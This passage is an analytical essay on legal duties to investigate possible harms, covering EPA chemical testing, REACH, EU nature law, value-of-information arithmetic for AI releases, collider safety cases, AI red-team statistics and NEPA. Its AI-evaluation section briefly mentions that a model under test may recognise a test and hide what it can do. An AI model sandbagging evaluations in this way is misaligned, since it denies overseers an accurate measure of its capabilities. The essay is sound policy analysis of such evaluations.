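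The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that EPA predicted in 2024 that it would issue about 14 orders a year under the new power, but issued none in 2025. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), EPA issued the last order in October 2024 and is unlikely to issue more until companies submit existing studies on several chemicals, which are due in 2027. EPA was legally required to finish evaluating 1,1,2-trichloroethane by June 2023, and has since agreed in court to finish by the end of 2026.

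A low threshold for suspicion was evidently not enough, because EPA has to decide on each test separately and defend each decision. EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders* describes drafting an order as complex and resource-intensive. Companies still complain that the orders are often badly designed. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C® Consortia Management Comments Quoted in Inside EPA Article* (2026), orders on nine chemicals in 2021 required a hand-wipe test of skin exposure that nobody had validated for the purpose, and some of the equipment was incompatible with the chemicals or not on sale. The source is a firm that manages testing for the companies, so it is not neutral, but such problems are what one would expect when a regulator designs experiments for factories it does not run.

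EPA has rarely used the higher "presents" threshold either. In the thirty years to 2006, it restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, and its officials told GAO that the legal standard discouraged them from trying.

For new chemicals, a "may present" finding instead requires EPA to restrict the chemical. The chemist and industry adviser Richard Engler (2026), in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, told senators that EPA applies the phrase to almost anything with more than a low hazard, however much data the company sends, so companies see no point in paying for tests. He is surely right that a restriction gives nobody a reason to investigate if no test result can lift it. But he is describing EPA's practice since 2016, and GAO had already found in 2005 that companies generally did not test new chemicals unless they had to.

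Committees in both houses of Congress drafted changes to the Act this year, but by the end of June nobody had introduced either draft as a bill, according to Beveridge & Diamond. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would let EPA use its 2016 power only after finding that existing information is insufficient and that testing is necessary. It would also require that the risk be "more likely than not" to occur before EPA could restrict a new chemical. In 1988 the manufacturers asked, unsuccessfully, for much the same standard to apply to tests. *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Legislation to Modernize TSCA* (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the health scientist Tracey Woodruff objected at a January hearing that the draft would make it harder for EPA to get the data it needs.

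Congress then put the matter off by extending EPA's authority to charge fees under the Act only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). After the November elections, Aidala and Hansen (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not change the substance of the Act.

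### Testing by default

Section 4 also lets EPA require tests on a chemical without any suspicion of harm, because there is a lot of it. EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Rules* gives the thresholds the agency adopted after a court asked it in 1990 to explain its criteria. A chemical qualifies if companies make or import at least a million pounds of it and it also meets a threshold for either release into the environment or human exposure. The release threshold is a million pounds or a tenth of the total, and the exposure threshold is 1,000 workers, 10,000 consumers or 100,000 members of the public. EPA can also decide case by case that a smaller exposure is significant. The 400 workers handling 2-ethylhexanoic acid would not have met the threshold for workers. The 2026 House draft would narrow this route by requiring both human exposure and substantial release.

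The European Union made the quantity of a chemical its main trigger. Its REACH regulation, adopted in 2006, has an article headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply a standard set of data. The set grows with the tonnage:

| Tonnes a year | Examples of what each tier adds |
|---|---|
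| 1 to 10 | Skin irritation, mutations in bacteria, short-term harm to water fleas |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day animal study, short-term harm to fish, a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day animal study, effects on the fetus, long-term harm to aquatic life |
| 1,000 or more | Fuller studies of reproduction, effects on the fetus in a second species |

Companies may argue that a particular test is unnecessary, for instance because good data exist on a closely related substance. For the more demanding animal studies in the top two tiers, they have to propose the test and wait for the agency to approve it.

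Default testing is attractive because no official has to build a case first. REACH has brought in data on more than 20,000 substances, while American regulators were arguing over a few hundred. Default testing also removes much of the incentive to stay ignorant that Wagner described, since a manufacturer can't sell a substance without the data. It can also reveal a harm that nobody suspected, provided the standard tests measure it. Those tests would not have caught the lymphoma linked to breast implants, but routine data on whether a substance persists in the environment would have given useful warning about chlorofluorocarbons.

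Basing test requirements on tonnage leads to a lot of testing on substances that turn out to be harmless, much of it on animals. Tonnage is also a crude proxy for danger, much as computing power is in California's AI law. A potent poison made in tiny quantities escapes the requirements, while a fairly harmless chemical made in bulk must be fully tested. At roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, 2-ethylhexanoic acid would fall in REACH's top tier without any argument about a "more-than-theoretical" risk. But REACH requires much less of companies that keep an intermediate chemical under strictly controlled conditions, so workers' use of gloves might well have been an issue again.

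In 2018 the agency found important safety information missing from roughly three-quarters of the registrations it checked. It tends to pick files that look worrying, so the rate across all registrations was probably lower. German federal agencies that screened the files on high-volume chemicals more systematically also found many gaps. Files often gave poor reasons for using data from a similar substance. The law at first required the agency to check only 5 per cent of registrations in each tonnage band, and in 2020 the EU raised that to 20 per cent. In the meantime a company with a deficient file could usually go on selling, despite the principle of "no data, no market".

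### Investigate unless harm can be excluded

Both triggers can miss a suspicious activity that nobody has studied. Under the original section 4, a lack of evidence about a chemical could prevent EPA from demanding any, and REACH's requirements don't apply to chemicals below its one-tonne threshold. Under European nature law, a lack of evidence is itself a reason to investigate.

The leading case concerned cockle dredging in the Wadden Sea, a shallow tidal sea on the Dutch coast where large numbers of birds feed. The Dutch government licensed the dredging, as it had for years, and two conservation groups objected that it damaged the seabed and took the birds' food. The EU's Habitats Directive requires an assessment of any project "likely to have a significant effect" on a protected site. In ordinary English, "likely" suggests more probable than not, which is the standard the American manufacturers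 wanted.

The Court of Justice read it very differently in its *Waddenzee* judgment of September 2004. It held that authorities must have a project assessed if they cannot exclude, on the basis of objective information, that it will have a significant effect. They may then approve it only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that it will leave the site's integrity unharmed. The first rule sets a very low threshold for investigation, and a drafter could adopt it without the second, which is strict precaution.

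Perhaps no one can ever completely exclude an effect, but the court made its rule workable by tying "significant" to the conservation objectives of the particular site. A dredger needs an assessment if it might reduce the food supply of a bird the site exists to protect, but not if it might only disturb the view. Without a list of such objectives, nearly everything would need investigating, and a company or an official would have to guess which effects counted.

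"Objective information" also has to exclude conjecture, as another EU ruling illustrates. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, because it feared the drug would breed resistant bacteria that would infect people. Its own scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not show an immediate risk. Pfizer, which made the drug, challenged the ban, but the EU's Court of First Instance upheld it in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002). The court held that regulators may act before the science is settled, but not on a purely hypothetical risk based on scientifically unverified conjecture. It also held that they may not insist on zero risk, which no product can achieve.

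That ruling concerned a ban, so it doesn't follow that a study needs as much support. It should need much less, by the arithmetic above. The ruling's wording is still close to Wald's: European judges reviewing a ban and an American judge reviewing a testing requirement both refused to accept mere conjecture, and neither set a numerical threshold. A developer or regulator will therefore have to judge a suspicion by the evidence for it, and reasonable people may disagree about whether that evidence is enough.

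### A threshold for sentience

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes a trigger of this kind for deciding how to treat beings that may or may not be able to feel pain or pleasure, a question that no statute covers well. He calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it is sentient and is rich enough to help us design precautions. He argues that we should then discuss what protection it is owed, without waiting for proof.

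He places a second category, the "investigation priority", below this one. A being belongs here if the evidence is not yet good enough to make it a candidate but further research could plausibly change that, and if human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. Suppose a couple of experiments hinted that snails respond to injury with more than a reflex, and nobody had run the obvious follow-up experiments. The answer would matter because people farm snails and poison them in gardens. On Birch's criteria, there would be a good case for funding the research, but not yet for changing how people treat snails.

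Birch's test has nearly the same conditions as section 4: some grounds for concern, not enough data, research that could supply them, and something like exposure. Both also set a lower bar for investigating than for acting. Birch is more explicit that the research must have a real chance of changing the classification. If no feasible experiment could tell us more about a creature, it should not be a priority for research, however worried we were. "Could plausibly" is about as vague as "more-than-theoretical", and I don't see how either could be made much more precise. The bigger difference is that EPA can order a manufacturer to investigate, while no one in particular is required to investigate snails.

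## How much investigation is enough

A company investigating a possible harm can always run one more test, so a duty to investigate must specify when to stop as well as when to start. Decision theorists base the stopping rule on the value of information. A test is worth running when the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the time and money the test takes. If the company would do the same thing whatever the result, even a cheap test is not worth running by this rule.

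### What a test is worth

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release an AI model that might have one serious defect. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model is harmful, in which case releasing it would cause a net loss of $900 million. If it is harmless, releasing it would bring gains of $100 million. Holding it back would bring no gain or loss. These figures are invented, and the sums count everyone affected, not only the developer.

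Releasing the model untested has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 95 − 45, or $50 million. With a perfect test, the developer would release the model only if it was harmless, which is worth 0.95 × 100, or $95 million. So perfect information adds $45 million. No investigation of this defect can be worth more than that, however thorough it is. In general, if *s* stands for the possible states of the world, *a* for the available acts and *U* for the payoff, the expected value of perfect information is

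EVPI = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

In the first term the developer chooses after learning the state, and in the second it chooses before.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the available test flags 80 per cent of harmful models and 10 per cent of harmless ones, and the developer releases the model only if the test does not flag it.

| Model | Result | Chance | Payoff ($m) | Contribution ($m) |
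|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Clean | 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% | 100 | 85.5 |
| Harmless | Alarm | 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Clean | 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% | −900 | −9 |
| Harmful | Alarm | 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to $76.5 million, so the test is worth 76.5 − 50, or $26.5 million. It prevents $36 million of expected losses and gives up $9.5 million of expected gains from harmless models that never come out. The general formula averages over the possible results *r*:

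EVSI = Σᵣ P(r) × maxₐ Σₛ P(s | r) × U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

Releasing the model breaks even when the chance of harm is 10 per cent. An alarm from the test raises the estimated chance from 5 to about 30 per cent, and a clean result lowers it to about 1 per cent. The test is valuable because release is worthwhile after a clean result but not after an alarm.

The same reasoning shows when to stop testing. After a clean result, a second run with independent errors is worth nothing. Even if it raised an alarm, the chance of harm would be 8.6 per cent, still below break-even, and the developer should release the model anyway. After an alarm, a second run is worth $10 million, because a clean result would lower the chance of harm to the same 8.6 per cent, which is low enough to release the model.

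Accepting a clean result but retesting a bad one makes sense here because the starting chance of harm is low, even though one would fear the same habit in a company eager to launch. If the chance had started at 50 per cent, one clean result would leave it at 18 per cent, which is too high. A second would bring it to about 5 per cent, so the clean result would need repeating. A rule that one clean test is always enough, or never enough, will therefore be wrong in some cases.

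Even a free test is not worth running if its result would not change the developer's decision. If the chance of harm is below about 1.4 per cent, an alarm is so likely to be false that the developer should ignore it. Above 33 per cent, even a clean result would not justify release. Between those limits the test has some value, about $12 million if the chance of harm is 3 per cent and $50 million if it is 15 per cent. A developer that can't tell which of those figures is right doesn't need to find out before testing. It only needs to decide whether the test is worth what it costs, which is easier because a test that costs less than $12 million is worth running in either case.

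### Why free evidence should not hurt

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers a rational person's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Someone who looks at the evidence first can choose the best act for each possible result, instead of one act for all of them. Their expected utility is therefore at least as high as it would be without looking, and it is higher unless a single act is best whatever the result.

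Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to tax policy. A government that can pick the best tax regime for each state will do at least as well, by its own measure, as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country.

The theorem has several conditions. "Free" means that looking takes no money or time and causes no missed opportunities. The person must update her beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Looking must not change the value of the acts or the facts that determine how well they turn out. She must also be able to tell which of the possible results she has received.

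Each condition can fail. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She could read a summary of the novel's plot for free, but it would spoil the suspense she wanted. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee also fails in strategic settings, where a person's acts change the probabilities of states of the world. A developer is often in such a setting, because regulators, rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers may react to what it knows.

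In Ahmed and Salow's own, stranger counterexample, a clock has a single hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, and a glance can locate the hand only to within one position. You may pay 60 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the position is an odd number, or the same for even. If the hand is at 53, after a glance you know only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you bet on even and lose. You would lose at every other position too, so you would do better not to look. A developer that knows its test is misleading can discount the result, but you can't discount your glance in the same way, because you can't tell exactly what evidence you have received. Some philosophers deny that a glance works like this, but Ahmed and Salow need only show that the theorem is not a platitude.

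They replace it with advice that is more useful to a drafter, which is to make what you do depend on the answer to a question. Investigating is rational if and only if it is a way of doing that. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one firm's evaluation programme, shows how an organisation can fall short. Findings arrived every fortnight, but the firm changed its production system only three times in five months. The firm was probably limited more by its capacity for repairs than by a lack of information, although a policy of bundling changes into a few releases would have left the same record. More testing would have done little for a firm limited in this way until it could act on the results faster.

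### When someone else bears the loss

If the developer bears only a tenth of the loss, $90 million, but keeps all the gains, releasing the model untested is worth 95 − 4.5, or $90.5 million, to the developer. After an alarm, when the chance of harm is about 30 per cent, releasing it is still worth about $44 million to the developer. The developer would therefore release the model whatever the test result, so the test is worth nothing to the developer, although it is worth $26.5 million to society. Even perfect information would be worth only $4.5 million to the developer.

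The developer isn't being dishonest or careless. Its break-even chance of harm is 53 per cent instead of 10, and even an alarm from this test can't raise the estimated chance of harm that high. If customers kept half the gains, the developer would still release after an alarm, but by a narrow margin.

This is the economic case for a duty to investigate, but it also shows that such a duty is not enough. A developer that must run the test will run it, file the alarm and release the model. The law also has to attach some consequence to an alarm, such as a bar on release or a report to a regulator who can impose one. Alternatively, it can make the developer bear more of the loss. In this example the developer starts to heed alarms once it bears about 26 per cent, and it would pay $5 million for the test once it bears about 40 per cent. (Liability can raise that share, though it can also discourage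 testing, as Wagner argued.)

### Waiting, and what cannot be undone

So far the test has taken no time. Delay costs something, but it also keeps a choice open, and in 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how to value that. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model. Someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land now or preserve it for the time being. Development is permanent, and the future benefits of each use become known only in the second period. If *D* and *K* are the second-period benefits of developing the land and of keeping it wild, the option value of waiting is

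E[max(D, K)] − max(E[D], E[K])

This is the value of perfect information again, but only someone who has not yet built can benefit from it. It can't be negative. Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, left it out by replacing uncertain benefits with their averages. The OECD calls it "quasi-option value" and points out that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, so it is zero if nobody will learn anything during the delay.

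Suppose that waiting a year would tell the developer for certain whether its model is harmful, but would reduce the gain from a harmless model to $80 million. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 80, or $76 million, against $50 million for releasing now. If the year brought no new information, waiting would be worth only 76 − 45, or $31 million, so the option value is $45 million. Waiting is better as long as the delay reduces the gain by less than $47 million. If the year brought only the imperfect test, that limit would be $31 million.

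Releasing now can be better than waiting if the developer can undo the release. Suppose that a year of use would reveal the defect just as surely, and that withdrawing the model then would limit the loss to $100 million. Releasing now is then worth 95 − 5, or $90 million, which is more than waiting is worth, and it remains the better choice as long as withdrawal keeps the loss below $380 million. This is the best argument for conditional release, but it fails for a product that nobody can recall, such as a model whose weights anyone can download and copy.

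Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a firm that learns both by scaling up a technology and by letting time pass. The firm can't scale back down, and it may care too little about harm to others. They prove that a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as it learns, gives the best guaranteed outcome whatever the firm privately knows. If the firm goes slower than the cap, it must see value in waiting, and society, which has more to lose, should see at least as much. In this model, information arrives with scale or time, and nobody decides how much research to pay for. The result therefore supports a gradual limit as an interim measure, but such a limit would not by itself make a firm investigate.

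### Tiny odds and vast stakes

These calculations need a probability, but for the worst harms there may be no past cases from which to estimate one. During the Second World War, some physicists on the American bomb project worried that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen and start a reaction that could spread through the whole atmosphere. By the first test in July 1945, they knew this was impossible, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

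In 1946, three Los Alamos physicists wrote up the reasoning on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation, and they chose the more dangerous assumption wherever the physics was uncertain. They did not try to estimate the odds of ignition. The losses always exceeded the gains. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could have produced them.

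Investigators have good reason to stop when a calculation like this shows that an action is safe even on the most pessimistic assumptions, because refining those assumptions can't change the decision. The physicists still thought more work was highly desirable, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

They had reason to be modest. In 1954, weapons designers from the same laboratory predicted that the Castle Bravo test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

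Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to make a general point about safety assessments. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. With *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that catastrophe follows if it is, the possibility of a flaw contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not a harsh assumption about a scientific argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all papers were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers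 are never retracted.

Their test case was particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. An influential 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and it took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the estimated risk.

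The experts had missed a gap in the safety case. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. But their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at under one in a trillion a year.

The main fear about CERN's Large Hadron Collider was that it would create a dangerous black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how CERN's 2003 safety report relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate. By 2008 physicists had questioned that argument, and CERN's new report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), relied on cosmic rays instead. A CERN committee called the result "proof". Investigators ought to replace weak arguments, but when the conclusion stays the same while the reasons for it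 change, readers should suspect that someone had settled on the conclusion first.

Ord and colleagues judged the physics paper behind the 2008 review more favorably because it contained three arguments, each meant to apply if the one before it failed. The first is that black holes should decay. If they don't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have left dangerous ones inside the Earth. If they can lose their charge, they should have destroyed dense stars such as white dwarfs long ago, but astronomers still observe these stars.

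They still thought the safety case was incomplete. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths in order to run the collider, and the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they knew of no good argument that it was.

Their method is weakest here, because nobody knows how likely disaster is if the safety argument fails. Their first example used one in a thousand only as an illustration. If the probability is one in a million instead, the flawed-argument term just doubles the report's estimate. When people discover a mistake in a proof that a machine is safe, they return to whatever they believed before reading the proof; the mistake does not make the machine dangerous. So the formula shows that a figure of one in a billion deserves little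 trust, but not how much higher the true figure is.

The same gap makes a value-of-information calculation too imprecise to set a budget for investigation. Perfect information could save at most 6.5 expected lives if the chance of disaster is one in a billion, but up to 6,500 if it is one in a million. Claiming more precision doesn't help. A physicist defending the collider spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that the estimate is far more likely than that to be wrong.

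A duty to investigate can require a plausible mechanism for harm before it requires a study. Otherwise, any unproven chance of catastrophe would be enough to demand research, and nothing might ever seem safe enough to do. Philosophers call a version of this worry "Pascal's mugging", in which someone exploits a tiny probability by attaching a huge enough threat to it. Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil, which has no plausible way of destroying the world and seems no more likely to do so than *not* dropping it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worry hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny. Those figures are expert judgements rather than statistics, but so are many of the probabilities that risk managers have to use.

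### Stopping rules in practice

Since few developers can fill in all these numbers, they use simpler rules. The easiest to write down is a fixed list of tests. Anyone can check whether the developer completed it, but completing it may show very little. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how little, using the same arithmetic by which it takes millions of rodents to rule out a one-in-a-million cancer risk. AdvBench, a widely used list, has 520 prompts. If the prompts are independent, a model's chances of passing them all are as follows.

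| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean sheet on 520 prompts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

A test that finds no failures is good evidence against a common failure but almost none against a rare one. As a rule of thumb, zero failures in *n* trials shows with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 520 prompts, that is one in 174, which would still allow more than 5,000 harmful answers a day on a service that answered a million such requests daily. Many prompts are also rewordings of one another. If they come in groups of 25 whose results are even weakly correlated, the list provides only about as much evidence as a list of unrelated prompts 29 per cent as long. A model may also have learned to refuse the particular wordings on a public list without becoming any safer.

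Another common rule is to stop when a set budget runs out. Most AI evaluations run every item a fixed number of times, according to *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Pilditch offers software that keeps testing where the score is still uncertain and stops where it has reached the precision the tester chose. In nine settings, with a target of a 97 per cent interval narrower than five percentage points, the software saved between 57 and 97 per cent of the planned runs and barely changed the scores. A developer could use the saved runs to test harder questions.

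A precise score can mislead when the harm is rare, because a model that has failed every attempt at a dangerous task also has a very precise score. Pilditch's software therefore treats the uncertainty in a score as five times larger when the success rate is below 1 per cent. This helps, but an interval five points wide is too wide to show whether a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The interval also measures only how well the tester knows the model's score on this test, which may be the wrong test for the harm in question.

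Kaur proposes that the developer keep testing until the evidence reaches a set strength, which depends on the stakes. If an unsafe release is *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe start at *O*, release is justified only once a clean result multiplies those odds by 1/(*L* × *O*) or less. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay needs a hundredfold reduction. If the unsafe model would fail once in 100 prompts and a safe one half as often, that reduction takes 915 clean prompts. If the unsafe model would fail once in 10,000 prompts, and a safe one again half as often, it takes about 92,000.

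Improving a test can provide more evidence than lengthening it. Kaur calculates that one campaign by skilled attackers would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts testing for a one-in-1,000 failure, if the campaign succeeded against 90 per cent of dangerous models and only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. The developer has to measure the success rate against dangerous models by attacking a model known to have the dangerous ability. Laboratories often build such models, but Kaur finds that they almost never publish the rate, and without it nobody can tell how much evidence a failed attack provides. Even a measured rate will be too high if the model under test can recognise a test and hide what it can do.

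None of these rules protects against a mistake in the reasoning that connects the tests to the conclusion. To guard against such mistakes, Ord and colleagues recommend seeking independent arguments that reach the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. They also suggest having a "red" team argue that the danger is real against a "blue" team that tries to assess it objectively, with repeated rounds of criticism.

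Investigators can agree because they all made the same mistake. For more than 30 years, biologists agreed that human cells have 48 chromosomes, but the correct number is 46. Kaur counts a repeated attack as independent only if it carries nothing over from the first attempt and has a different operator, or at least a new random start. A developer that wants to stop investigating because two teams agree should be able to show that the second team chose its own methods and had not seen the first team's answer.

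## Investigating before approval: environmental impact assessment

Before a government approves a dam, a road or a mine, environmental law requires someone to study what the project would do to its surroundings and publish the results. This process is called environmental impact assessment. The United States introduced it in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, and most other countries have since adopted some form of it.

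NEPA requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects that they carry out, pay for or permit. It does not require them to choose the least harmful option, so few laws come closer to imposing only a duty to investigate. From 1978 to 2025 every agency followed regulations written by the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a small office that advises the President.

### An assessment from start to finish

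In 1978 a company applied for a permit to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. Opponents sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court, whose opinion in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) describes the environmental impact assessment in enough detail to follow each step.

**Screening** decides how much study a project needs. Agencies keep lists of routine actions, called categorical exclusions, that normally have no significant effect and need no further study unless something about the case is unusual. If the effects are probably not significant, or their significance is unknown, the agency writes a short environmental assessment. If they are likely to be significant, as with the ski resort, it must write a full environmental impact statement. In 2014, GAO reported an official estimate that about 95 per cent of actions were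 excluded and under 1 per cent needed a full statement.

**Scoping** determines which effects to study. The Forest Service studied effects on water, soil, wildlife, air and traffic, including those from the houses and lodges that a resort would bring to nearby private land. The buildings mattered because their wood smoke would measurably affect the air, while the ski area itself would not.

The next step is to compare **alternatives**. The Forest Service compared five levels of development, from no resort to one with 16 lifts and 10,500 skiers at a time. It found that without countermeasures, the valley's air quality would fall below state standards even if no resort were built. A study of the resort alone would not have shown this.

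The agency then circulates a draft for comment. When the Forest Service did this in 1982, the state's Department of Game replied that more than 30,000 mule deer used the area most likely to be affected, and that the herd could shrink by more than half. The Forest Service kept its own estimate of a possible 15 per cent loss and summarised the state's view in the final statement.

In July 1984, the regional forester approved a resort with 16 lifts for 8,200 skiers, the second-largest option, and told his staff to work with local officials on limiting the damage. Four organisations appealed and then sued.

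### When the information is missing

The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) set out the best-known version of its rule on missing information. An agency writing a full environmental impact statement had to disclose any gap in its information about a reasonably foreseeable significant harm. It then had to obtain the missing information if this was "essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives" and the overall costs of getting it were not "exorbitant".

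The first condition works like a value-of-information test, since an agency could skip research that had no bearing on its choice. The second works differently, because CEQ told agencies to count money, staff and delay as costs but said they did not have to weigh these against the severity of the possible harm. Agencies were to judge the costs by the needs of the whole programme. On that reading, a poorly funded programme could refuse to pay for a study of a grave danger, while a well-funded programme had to pay for a study of a much smaller danger.

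Still, "exorbitant" set a high standard. CEQ had proposed replacing it with a duty to make "reasonable efforts", but restored it after critics objected that the standard was high because agencies were reluctant to look for information.

If the costs were exorbitant, or nobody knew how to get the information, the agency had to write four things in its statement:

1. that the information was incomplete or unavailable;
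2. why it mattered for judging the harm;
3. a summary of the credible scientific evidence that did exist;
4. the agency's own evaluation of the harm, using theories or research methods that scientists generally accept.

The summary had to include credible opposing views as well as the view that suited the agency. The last item stopped agencies from leaving out a harm because they knew too little about it.

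Agencies also had to evaluate improbable catastrophes, as long as the analysis had credible scientific support, was not "pure conjecture" and stayed within the "rule of reason", the courts' term for common sense. They did not have to estimate how likely these catastrophes were, though CEQ encouraged them to do so when the figures were fairly reliable.

Some commenters on the rule wanted agencies to have no duty until someone had produced scientifically credible evidence of harm. CEQ refused. Under its rule, a gap in the information triggered the duty, and credibility was a standard for the evidence used afterwards. This avoids the problem Judge Wald saw in chemical testing, where a regulator would need a study's results before it could ask for the study.

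However, the rule on missing information applied only to full environmental impact statements. An agency that did not know whether the effects were significant, and so wrote a short assessment instead, was exempt.

### Why CEQ dropped worst-case analysis

The original 1978 rule was stricter. An agency that went ahead without the information had to publish a "worst case analysis" and state how likely the worst case was. For a proposed oil port, that could mean describing the effects of a tanker losing its entire cargo.

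In 1983 CEQ suggested that the worst-case analysis rule should apply only above some minimum probability. Yost (1983), in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, replied that the rule's whole purpose was to direct professional attention to improbable but conceivable consequences. CEQ withdrew the suggestion the next year, and then decided to abolish worst-case analysis.

CEQ's main reason was that worst-case analysis had no natural end, since anyone could make a worst case worse by adding one more thing that goes wrong. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, told CEQ that no one knew how to do such an analysis. CEQ also complained that lawsuits were forcing agencies to spend time on scenarios that decision-makers did not find useful.

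Slovic was probably right about ski resorts. The Los Alamos physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere could work out a worst case because physics limited how much energy the reaction could release, but nothing similar limits what might happen to a valley. Yet the old rule gave agencies a reason to pay for studies, an advantage that CEQ did not discuss. An agency that declined to pay had to publish an alarming scenario instead. The 1986 rule still required agencies to evaluate the harm by accepted methods but no longer made them publish a worst case, so they had less reason to pay for a study.

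### Informed but harmful decisions

The Methow Valley case reached a federal appeals court in 1987, after the rule on worst-case analysis had changed. The judges held that the Forest Service still needed a worst-case analysis of the effects on deer, because they thought the old rule only restated what the Act already required. They also held that the agency had to develop measures to protect the valley before granting a permit.

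The Supreme Court unanimously reversed both rulings in 1989. Justice John Paul Stevens found that the worst-case analysis requirement came from CEQ, not from NEPA. NEPA required agencies to describe effects under uncertainty, but not by that method. It also required them to discuss how to reduce the harm, but not to adopt a complete plan for doing so. Stevens wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action," so the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer in the herd.

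No one had to establish whether the 15 or the 50 per cent estimate was more accurate, either. The magistrate who tried the case had found that the essential information was available, and the final statement included both estimates. An agency can therefore meet this duty by reporting a disagreement, even if more research might have resolved it.

Stevens thought publication itself put pressure on the agency and warned others who could act. Most of the damage from the Methow Valley resort, which was never built, would have come from development on private land, which the county could control but the Forest Service could not.

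### What remains of the American duty

Congress amended NEPA in June 2023 as part of a deal on the federal debt ceiling. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *Debt Ceiling Legislation Includes Significant Amendments to National Environmental Policy Act* explains that an agency deciding what level of review a project needs may now rely on any reliable data source. The agency need not do new scientific research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and the overall cost and time are not unreasonable.

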